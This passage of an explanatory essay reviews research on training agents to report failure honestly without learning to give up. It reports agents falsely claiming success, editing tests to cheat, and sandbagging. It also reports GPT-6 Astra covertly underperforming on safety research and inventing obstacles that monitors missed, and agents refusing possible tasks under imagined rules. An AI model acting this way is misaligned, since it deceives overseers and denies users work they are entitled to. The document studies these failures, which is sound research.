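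### Paying too much for trying

Given this race, one possible fix is to reward honest attempts so heavily that the model never comes close to collapse. This worked up to a point on the code task. The table shows the results after 100 training steps for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, with one run at each ratio.

| *pr* / *b* at the start | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
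|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 3, the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy, and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, did so for 48% of them. Neither model had an incentive to do this, because calling a correct program buggy earns nothing, while calling it correct always earns a reward. The cause was again shared parameters, since training that made "buggy" more likely on buggy programs also made it more likely on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov had measured how strongly an update on one kind of program affects the other, and from this they predicted the ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2, between the two ratios they then tested.

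The spillover also works in the other direction and explains the poor result at 1.25. An honest attempt already paid more than a bluff there, but the model still fell from 66% to zero before it began to recover. On correct programs, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to say it there made the model say it about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to their formula, so that honesty rises at a given step only if

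*pr* / *b* > 1 + κ

Here *p* is the current success rate on the programs about which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ (kappa) is the relative strength of the pull from the correct programs. On code, 1 + κ starts at about 2.1, measured against the plain success rate, and falls toward 1 as the model's verdicts on the correct programs settle. So there was almost no ratio at which the model improved on buggy programs from the start without getting worse on correct ones.

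When the coding model trained on buggy programs alone, the early fall disappeared, and the model recognized 92% of them after 10 steps. By step 30, it also called every correct program buggy. An agent that trains only on tasks it can do might similarly learn never to admit that a task is impossible.

### Generous, then cut

The ratio rises as the model improves, so a reward that would teach a weak model to give up can be safe for a more capable one. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose a schedule they call "generous, then cut". The developer first gives a large reward for attempts that pass the check. Once the model succeeds often enough that the ratio would be above 1 with a smaller reward, the developer cuts the reward to that level.

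They tried it on both versions of the logic puzzle. In a single run on the easier version, they trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. Because the model's success rate had risen to 0.87, the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the large drop in honesty that models had gone through when they started at that reward.

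The harder version is the better test because models that started at the lower payment did not recover properly. Their honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%. The researchers first trained a model with no payment for bluffing, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, and then introduced the reward that had failed. In three runs from that one model, honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%.

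For an agent that can admit failure, being generous means giving *low* credit for giving up at first and raising it later. Suppose a developer wants to end with a credit of 0.6, but the agent succeeds only half the time. The ratio of success rate to credit would be 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, low enough to risk a collapse. She could start with a credit of 0.2, for a ratio of 2.5, and wait until the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Raising the credit to 0.6 would then give a ratio of 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17.

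But the first phase can discourage abstaining too much. When Gao and colleagues gave no credit for abstaining at the start, the model stopped doing it. Credit in the second phase couldn't bring abstention back, because the model no longer produced any "I don't know" answers to reinforce. The developer in the example would need to check that her agent still gives up occasionally before she raises the credit.

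### Larger models and longer tasks

All these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and many of the results come from a single run. Most of the tasks required one answer, and the longest were a maze of up to 50 moves and a 12-turn game. None involved an agent working for hours on real software.

A larger model would succeed more often at these tasks, so a collapse would be less likely. But when a model always solves a task, GRPO has no failures to compare with the successes, so developers have reason to train on tasks that the model often fails. Training is more likely to favor giving up on those tasks.

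Long tasks could make the problem worse, because the agent can give up at any point. Suppose fixing a bug takes 50 steps and the agent has a 2% chance of giving up at each one. Even if it never makes a mistake, it will finish only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If an admitted failure earns a credit of 0.4, the agent's ratio would be below 1.

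## Do current agents give up too early or press on too long?

Outsiders rarely know how companies reward agents much larger than the models that collapsed, so they have to test which mistakes those agents make. An agent can press on with an impossible task or give up on one it could have done. A test needs both kinds of task to catch both mistakes, but many tests measure only one of the mistakes closely.

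### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, turned possible tasks into impossible ones. They started with 2,327 tasks from four existing collections. Each task gives the agent a fixed list of tools, such as functions for finding a product or changing a flight. The researchers had three leading models attempt the tasks, then removed tools that every successful attempt had used. An agent asked to pay a bill, for example, might have no payment tool.

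This produced 1,036 impossible tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and agreed that 94.7% were truly impossible. In most of the remaining tasks that they could explain, another listed tool did the same job as the missing one.

Nine models then attempted the impossible tasks, with instructions to check first whether they had the tools they needed and to reply "STOP" if they didn't. The false-continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which a model didn't stop. The table gives this rate, averaged across the four collections, for five of the nine models, including the best and the worst.

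| Model | Possible tasks completed | False-continue rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Most of the models did worst on τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which isn't in the table, pressed on with 99.1% of the impossible tasks there. Models used 2.3 to 5 times as much text on attempts where they pressed on as on attempts where they stopped.

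These rates probably overstate how often an agent would mislead someone. A response counted as pressing on unless it contained "STOP" or a similar phrase. One model responded to a missing tool by suggesting outside services the user could try, which is fairly close to admitting it couldn't do the task. The instructions also told models not to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge, so a model that knew the answer and gave it broke the test's rules, although many users would be happy with the answer.

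The study doesn't report how often models wrongly gave up on possible tasks. GPT-5.5 had the lowest false-continue rate but failed almost half of the possible tasks, and some of those failures may have been cases where it wrongly gave up. An appendix combines the results for possible and impossible tasks into one score, but that score doesn't separate wrongly giving up from other failures.

The same gap makes the study's most encouraging result hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of models, in which one planned the work and the other carried it out. With Qwen3.5-122B as the planner and GPT-OSS-120B as the executor, the false-continue rate fell to 2.6%, compared with 57.8% and 24.3% for the two models working alone. Planning first may well reveal that a tool is missing. But the researchers tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that rejected everything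 would have scored perfectly.

### Claiming success after a failure

Pressing on does less harm if the agent admits at the end that it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim success instead. Part of the study uses AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like email, shopping and payments. When an agent finishes a task, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, and a program separately checks whether the agent made the right changes in the apps. A run is a false success if the agent recorded "success" but the program found a failure, so nobody has to interpret the agent's wording.

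Agents claimed success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). These figures exclude runs in which the agent recorded no status. They also exclude two of the four agent designs, which recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. The models were old, from the period of GPT-4o.

The 75.8% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how reliable an agent's claim of success is. The two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and based on Advani's counts, roughly 71% of those claims were false.

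Newer models did better on a customer-service test called tau2-bench. Eight of them together failed 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. In 616 of these failures (36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations), the agent's last message claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason about why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

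Many developers use a second model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On tau2-bench, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even when given the full list of task requirements. On AppWorld, where judges had to tell false successes from admitted failures, the best score was 0.54.

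The judges relied on how finished the work looked. On tau2-bench, they took a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the job, so an agent that admitted failure looked worse than one that lied about it. AppWorld agents don't write a closing message, and there the judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up. If a developer used judges like these to reward agents in training, the agents would learn to sound confident.

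A simple program that counts words and short phrases caught 72% of the false successes when it could flag 10% of conversations for a person to check. The best judge caught 13% under the same limit. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse on a kind of customer service it hadn't trained on. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the best models of late 2026 might do better.

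In the part of tau2-bench that covers technical support for phones, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer there could check whether the phone's problem was fixed. One setting isn't enough to show that this checking caused the low rate, but the result fits the payment example, in which better checks made hiding a failure less profitable.

### Giving up on tasks that were possible

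Early evidence suggested that agents gave up too early. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on websites modelled on real ones, such as an online shop and a discussion forum. A few of the tasks were impossible, so the instructions told the agent to stop if it thought it couldn't do the task. GPT-4 then called about 55% of the achievable tasks impossible. Removing the instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.7% to 14.4%.

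*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found nearly the opposite with models only a little newer (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each). The models had to plan a series of actions, such as moving packages between cities by truck and plane. The researchers made some tasks impossible, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city, and told the models how to declare a task unsolvable. The models correctly did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks (8.9%). They wrongly declared a possible task unsolvable just once in 1,440 attempts, although they failed most of those attempts in other ways.

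Permission to stop doesn't always make an agent give up. The difference may come from what the agent can see. A web agent sees one page at a time, so it can conclude that a button doesn't exist when it just hasn't found it yet. The planning models could get a full description of the situation, so they had less to search for. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing their results doesn't reliably measure progress since 2023.

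More recent models still give up on things they can do. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed how simulated users behaved while keeping every task possible. A user might mention one request at a time or leave out details until the agent asked for them. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the user's personality to find ones that made the agent fail more often. GPT-5.4's average score fell in all 12 settings, by 6 to 34 percentage points.

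They then compared 139 pairs of conversations. In each pair, GPT-5.4 completed a task for an ordinary user and failed the same task for a more difficult one. Three of the six kinds of mistake they defined are forms of giving up:

- The agent rejects a possible request because it imagines a rule against it.
- The agent drops a request that depends on a condition, when it could have checked the condition.
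- The agent assumes it lacks a tool that it has.

In one conversation, a customer wanted to change the delivery address on a laptop order and swap the laptop for another model. The agent said shop policy allowed only one change to an order and asked the customer to choose. The customer chose the address and never got the other laptop. With the ordinary user, the same agent had made both changes.

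This is unusually good evidence of false surrender, because the agent's success shows that it could do the task. But it doesn't show how common false surrender is, since Xie and colleagues give no frequencies for the three kinds of giving up and warn that their 139 pairs are not a representative sample. They picked pairs in which the agent had failed, and left out those where the cause was unclear. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes another trigger, in which models abandon a task after a temporary tool error, when a person would probably try again.

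### Scores that reward doing nothing

A benchmark can also hide false surrender by giving credit for it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, which grades an agent mainly by checking the company's database at the end of the conversation. Some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, and the right response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. It would have received the same credit as an agent that looked up the rules and explained to the customer why it couldn't change the ticket.

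The combined score in Cheng and colleagues' appendix has a similar weakness. It counts an agent as correct if it stops on an impossible task or completes a possible one. Their version of τ-bench has 107 impossible tasks and 165 possible ones, so an agent that replied "STOP" every time would score

107 / (107 + 165) = 39%

The best of the nine models working alone scored 37.1%. By this measure, the most successful agent would be one that never helped anyone.

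### When an agent can ask for help

Letting an agent stop can reduce cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions or cheating, for example by editing the tests. When agents could stop and flag the problem for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%.

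That is a large improvement from a simple change. But flagging a problem was always right on these tasks, so the results don't show how often the same agents would flag a task that had no problem. That rate matters because a programmer who has to answer 30 unnecessary questions a day will soon stop reading them.

An agent's report of a problem can also be false. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company's GPT-6 Astra model did weaker work on some safety research without admitting it. Employees had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items on tasks described as AI capabilities research, and about 10% on tasks described as safety research.

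The weaker work tended to accompany ethical doubts about the task, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of these cases. A made-up obstacle is harder to deal with than a refusal because it looks just like an honest report of failure. OpenAI's monitoring systems missed most of these cases.

Later that month, OpenAI reported the reverse problem in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions. A developer who wants honest reports therefore has to check whether the obstacles an agent reports are real and whether it left any out.

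### Testing both errors together

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, and should refuse the other or ask a question first. In one pair, a user asks the agent to find and save the boarding pass for booking STN-48291. The other version leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several boarding passes. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

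The test covers more than impossible tasks. Some of the requests are ambiguous, and others would do damage that nobody could undo. Here are three of the 17 models and the average for all of them:

| Model | Tasks it should do | Tasks it should stop on | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
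| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same score for pairs, but Gemini is better at getting work done and Opus is better at stopping when it should. Opus was also the only model that did better on the tasks it should stop on than on the others. A company choosing between them would want to see separate scores for the two kinds of task.

An agent can fail a task in the first column without giving up, by trying and missing a step. Half of the tasks ask only for information, and an agent fails those only if a judge model classifies its response as refusing, asking a question or raising a problem. Liu and colleagues report that scores were 9.8 points lower on the other half, where the agent has to change something. The average for the information tasks is therefore about 85%, so agents wrongly held back on roughly 15% of them. On the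 matching tasks where they should have held back, they failed to do so 38% of the time.

This estimate is rough and relies on a judge model. That judge had an easier task than Advani's, because it only had to recognize a refusal in the agent's answer, while Advani's had to work out whether the agent had really done something. If the estimate is about right, agents err more often by pressing on, but they hold back too often for developers to ignore the problem.

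Stopping late can be as bad as not stopping. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the requirements for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the traveler without a flight. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only partway through, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received the information that should have stopped them.

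Newer models aren't reliably better at deciding when to continue and when to stop. Later Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by stopping when they should, with gains of 13 and 22 points. Later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more of the tasks they should complete but got worse at stopping.

Researchers have measured pressing on too long much better than giving up too early, because they can remove a tool that a task requires and know that the agent should stop. Giving up too early is as hard to prove in a test as it is to grade in training, and in both cases the best evidence is that the same agent succeeded on another attempt. A fair test should therefore report how often each agent presses on with impossible tasks and how often it gives up on tasks that it completes on other attempts.

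Reporting the two error rates separately also lets users work out how many errors of each kind to expect. Suppose an agent presses on with 40% of impossible tasks and gives up on 10% of the ones it can do. Out of 1,000 tasks, if 50 are impossible and it can do the rest, it will press on with 20 and wrongly give up on 95. If 500 are impossible, it will press on with 200 and wrongly give up on 50. Most people usually ask for things that are possible, so a fairly low rate of wrongly giving up can still waste more of their requests than a high rate of pressing on.

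## How can training reward honest reports and keep the pressure to succeed?

A developer who measures both error rates can tell whether an agent tends to give up or to press on, but she still has to decide how to retrain it. Giving the agent credit for admitting failure can teach it to stop trying. Researchers have tried four ways to avoid this.

| Approach | What earns reward | What it leaves alone | Main cost |
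|---|---|---|---|
| Change what training maximizes | Succeeding, then avoiding errors | Whether the agent says truthfully why it stopped | Many attempts at each task |
| Always answer and state a confidence | Right answers and accurate confidence | When to give up, which the developer decides later | Finishing even hopeless tasks |
| Score a separate report | An accurate account of what the agent did | The task reward, even if the agent got it by cheating | A second output to write and judge |
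| Preserve existing candor | Success, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model | Whether the starting model was candid enough | Sometimes a lower success rate |

### Change what training maximizes

With a credit of *c* for giving up, ordinary training maximizes the average reward:

P(success) + *c* × P(giving up)

*GracefulRL*, the method proposed in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, maximizes this instead:

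(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error))

If *c* is 0, only success counts, and if *c* is 1, giving up is as good as succeeding. For values in between, success is best, giving up is second and an error is worst, as in ordinary training.

The difference comes from the logarithm, which responds to proportional changes. Doubling a success rate from 0.001 to 0.002 raises its logarithm as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. The first improvement adds 0.001 to the average reward and the second adds 0.4, so under the average reward an agent that has nearly stopped trying gains almost no reward by starting to try again.

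The analysis of abstention collapse used an answer rate σ and an internal number *v* that controls it. If the agent is right with probability *p* when it answers, ordinary training pushes on *v* with a force of

σ(1 − σ) × (*p* − *c*)

and GracefulRL with a force of

(1 − σ) × [(1 − *c*) − *c*σ(1 − *p*) / (1 − σ(1 − *p*))]

The σ at the front, which made the push fade, has gone. With *p* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.4, the two compare like this:

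| Answer rate (σ) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push from ordinary training | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Push from GracefulRL | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

These figures are averages over every attempt the agent might make, but real training sees only a small group of attempts at a time. GracefulRL shares a weight of 1 − *c* among the successes in a group and a weight of *c* among all the attempts that avoided an error. It then compares each attempt with the group's average. Leaving out a small smoothing term, it gives these results for the same groups of eight that showed how ordinary training can favor giving up:

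| Eight attempts at one task (*c* = 0.4) | Success | Giving up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 3 surrenders, 4 errors | +0.575 | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| 3 surrenders, 5 errors | – | +0.083 | −0.050 |
| 5 successes, 2 surrenders, 1 error | +0.052 | −0.068 | −0.125 |
| 8 surrenders | – | 0 | – |

In the first group, giving up scored 0.125 above the average under ordinary training, but it scores slightly below the average under GracefulRL. The agent still learns nothing from a group in which it gives up all eight times, so the method needs groups large enough to include a rare success. In the maze experiment with *c* at 0.8, agents trained on groups of 16 or 32 attempts ended up retreating every time, while an agent trained on groups of 64 still reached the goal sometimes.

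GracefulRL also makes an agent bolder than the break-even rule would. Under both, the agent should always try when *p* is at least *c*. When *p* is lower, the agent should never try under the break-even rule, but GracefulRL's formula is highest when it tries a fraction (1 − *c*) / (1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* at 0.4, an agent with a 20% chance of success would try 75% of the time. A developer therefore can't determine the agent's caution directly from *c*, as she could in theory with an ordinary credit.

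The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five values of *c* at once, adding a sentence to each problem to indicate which value applied. For *c* = 0 they told the model to be very optimistic and always answer, and for *c* = 0.8 they told it to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, an American math competition for high school students, the careful setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

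If the optimistic setting almost never abstained, it solved about 21% of the problems and the careful setting solved about 18%. The careful setting would then have been right on roughly two-thirds of the problems it answered, far better than the optimistic setting's one in five but short of the 80% that the break-even rule would require. The same model could also change its caution when told to, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues had little success with stated penalties.

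In Minesweeper, a model that received a credit of 0.5 for surviving cleared 77.4% of its boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model that received no credit. The researchers suspect that learning to play safely led the model to positions that were easier to win. The model with no credit made most of its errors late in the game, when winning had become unlikely and only a gamble could still earn any reward. However, a credit of 0.25 didn't raise the success rate, so developers can't count on a survival credit to do so.

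Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. The researchers tested the math-trained model on questions about topics such as history and medicine, many of which had no good answer. They scored it from 0 to 1, with lower scores for answering questions it should decline or declining ones it should answer. The model scored 0.472 with *c* at 0.2 and 0.677 with *c* at 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat model of the same size.

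### Credit that depends on the task

A developer can also keep the usual objective and vary the credit with the difficulty of the task, as Pan and colleagues do. They found that it matters where she applies the adjustment. They first changed the reward for abstaining directly. Suppose a group has one right answer with a reward of 1, five wrong answers with −1 each and two abstentions with 0 each. Raising the reward for each abstention to 0.67 lifts the group's average from −0.5 to −0.33, so the right answer's lead over the average shrinks from 1.5 to 1.33. On hard questions, this weakens the signal from the rare right answers, which the model most needs to learn from.

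This version lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. Pan and colleagues therefore compute each attempt's lead over the average and then adjust the figure for abstentions, which doesn't affect the signal from right and wrong answers. This kept accuracy almost unchanged. But when they applied the adjustment at 30% strength, both accuracy and the quality of abstention collapsed, so the method may be sensitive to the strength of the adjustment.

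Gao and colleagues use a simpler test. If none of the attempts in a group is right, abstaining earns as much as a right answer would. If even one is right, abstaining costs as much as an error. Training has two stages, somewhat like the "generous, then cut" schedule. At first, part of the data rewards only success, so groups made up of errors and abstentions can't pull the model toward silence. The rest of the data keeps abstention from dying out. In the second stage, the new rule applies to everything. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions:

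| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for success only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed credit for abstaining | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Credit only if every attempt fails | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The adjusted credit recovered about 8 of the 21 right answers per 100 that the fixed credit had lost, but it added 5 wrong ones, so it eased the trade-off without removing it. The rule also prevents the developer from controlling how cautious the model is, because a question the model gets right even once in a group of attempts counts as one it should answer. Whether that happens depends partly on luck. If the model has a 10% chance of being right on each of eight attempts, all eight will fail 43% of the time, so the model could be rewarded for abstaining on a question one day and penalized for it another day.

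*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies adjusted credit to agents that search for information before they answer. Before training for abstention, the researchers measure how often a version of the model that never abstains gets each question right. If that chance is *p*, refusing earns 1 − *p*, so the agent gains by answering when *p* is above one-half. A correction lowers the reward for refusing toward −1 if the agent refuses much more often than its measured ability warrants, and raises it toward 1 if the agent refuses much less often.

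### Always answer, and state a confidence

A developer can also avoid rewarding abstention by training the model to answer every question and report how confident it is, as Che and colleagues propose. Whoever uses the model then sets a confidence threshold, such as 0.9 for a pharmacy, and discards any answer below it.

This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. Che and colleagues score it with the Brier rule, which subtracts the squared gap between the confidence and what happened. If the model states a confidence *q*, it scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and 1 − *q*² when it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

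| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the push toward *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which grows with the error. If a model states 0.01 for answers it gets right 90% of the time, training therefore pushes its stated chance up strongly, whereas there was hardly any upward push on a model that had almost stopped answering.

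Under the Brier rule alone, a model that is unsure of its answer can raise its average score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating that it has no confidence in it. An honest model with probability *p* of being right earns 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.79 when *p* is 0.3 and 1 when *p* is 0. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for being right, and show that its weight has to be above 1. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the average score with a weight of exactly 1, but 0.11 with the weight of 2 that they used.

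They tested this on the mix of easy and hard questions that had made models refuse nearly everything. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared gap fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of easy questions above the threshold, 94% accuracy and an average squared gap of 0.05.

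A small classifier read these models' confidence from their internal activity, so the results don't show that a model would say how sure it is. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* compared GracefulRL with an earlier method in which models write down their confidence, and GracefulRL got more answers right at the same error rate. On AIME, the earlier method's accuracy peaked about halfway through training and then fell, although the model's stated confidence kept getting more accurate. A smaller model stated only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 on its training problems. The earlier method gave correctness a weight of exactly 1, which may be why. Neither paper compares GracefulRL with a method that uses a weight above 1, so it is unclear which approach is better.

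Requiring an answer keeps up the pressure to succeed because every task gives the model a graded attempt to learn from. But it also makes the model carry on with tasks it is unlikely to complete. It is a poor fit for irreversible actions, since an agent that deletes the wrong records and then reports a confidence of 0.3 has disclosed its doubt too late for anyone to prevent the loss.

*Knowing When to Quit* offers a partial solution: a small network that reads a model's internal activity as it works and stops it when the estimated chance of success drops too low. On olympiad math problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the network stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for simpler stopping rules. Because the network doesn't change the model, it can't teach the model to give up. The method would still need testing on agents,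 whose chance of success may depend on files they haven't opened yet.

### Score the report separately

A user who sees a confidence of 0.3 knows that something may be wrong, but not what the agent did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to give fuller reports. After the model answers, it receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a coding test and then admits to cheating, it keeps the full reward for the test and earns another for the admission.

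In the payment example, paying a worker for an admitted failure made failure more comfortable. Confessions avoid this because an accurate report of a success is rewarded too, so the difference in reward between success and failure stays the same. The judge also doesn't need an answer key, so a developer could request confessions in almost any kind of training.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way for a model to score well on its confession, even though the judge can make mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns more reward on average by tricking the grader. In the confession, a lie might also get past the judge half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, and the judge can check that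 line. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, the model earns more reward by telling the truth.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting wrong counts in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

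This is the best evidence for the argument, because the judge was equally easy to fool in both places. However, these confessions were easy to check, since anyone can count the words in the sentence they point to. If an agent left an inconvenient study out of a literature review and claimed it had left nothing out, the judge would have to search the literature to catch the lie, so a lie might pass as often as the truth. The obstacles that GPT-6 Astra invented in its safety research may be similarly hard to check.

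OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and put it through tests designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of all test cases. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, it failed to admit 8.8% of its misbehavior. OpenAI found that nearly all of these failures came from real confusion, such as not noticing a mistake.

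Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. In most tests, the trained model was more likely to admit that its misbehavior had broken an instruction and less likely to say that it wasn't sure. But it did worse on a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), in which it was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases it failed, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

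Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But a developer who wants to know what an agent can do needs the missing reason, because without it a deliberate failure looks like an honest one.

A model's confessions may improve because it became more honest, or only because it checks its work more thoroughly and finds more to admit. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a test in which the untrained model knowingly lies in its confession.

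Confession training changes the parameters the model uses for its work, so it could have side effects on that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the model does its main task. Developers can make this reporter as suspicious as they like without making the agent less capable.

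### Cheating can still pay

Confessing doesn't reduce the reward a model gets for the original misconduct. A model with a 50% chance of tricking the grader and a 10% chance of solving the problem still does better by cheating, whether or not it confesses afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." This arrangement is more generous than the aviation waiver, which spares a pilot a penalty but doesn't reward her for breaking the rule.

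In the payment example, the worker was better off slacking when half of his failures passed as successes. That remains true if he can keep the money after confessing. A bonus for an accurate report doesn't give him a reason to work harder either, because he gets the same bonus whether he works hard or not. He would still slack and keep the money, but he would report it honestly.

She is still better off than before, because she now knows which successes were false. She can use this to improve her checks, and once they miss fewer than a third of failures, hard work is again the better strategy. A developer can do the same by reading the confessions and fixing the tests that the model learned to exploit. These fixes remove the reward for later cheating without lowering the reward for any attempt that led to a confession.

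She could instead skip the repair and deduct points for whatever the model admits. *HACKTRACE* (2026) includes a test of such a penalty in training on code. With a large enough penalty on self-reported cheating, the model solved the problem honestly in 17% to 18% of attempts, compared with 3% to 6% under ordinary training. In a longer set of runs, it cheated in only 0.8% of attempts. So punishing admissions can work, at least for a few hundred steps of training.

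But the penalty also fell on honest solutions, which lost an average of 0.6 points of reward in one comparison. *HACKTRACE* mainly proposes a detector trained on the model's behavior instead of the model's own account of it. This detector cut cheating about as well and almost never penalized honest work. Taking points from a model for admitting something also gives it a reason to stop admitting it, which is the problem confessions were meant to solve. A developer with a good independent detector can avoid that risk.

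### Keep the candor a model already has

Some models already admit their failures before they start this kind of training. Rewarding only success might leave that habit unchanged, since the reward doesn't depend on it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that whether the habit survives is close to random.

The main task was a number puzzle called Countdown, in which a model combines four numbers to reach a target. Each of the 20 training runs started with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to report its failures, and rewarded it only for solving puzzles. The runs differed only in their random choices, such as the order of the puzzles. At the end, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the test puzzles and admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures.

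Training had no consistent effect on how often models admitted their failures. The starting model admitted 67.7% of its failures, and the trained models averaged 62.8%, with ten above the starting model's rate and ten below it. When the models didn't admit a failure, they either said nothing about it or claimed success. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

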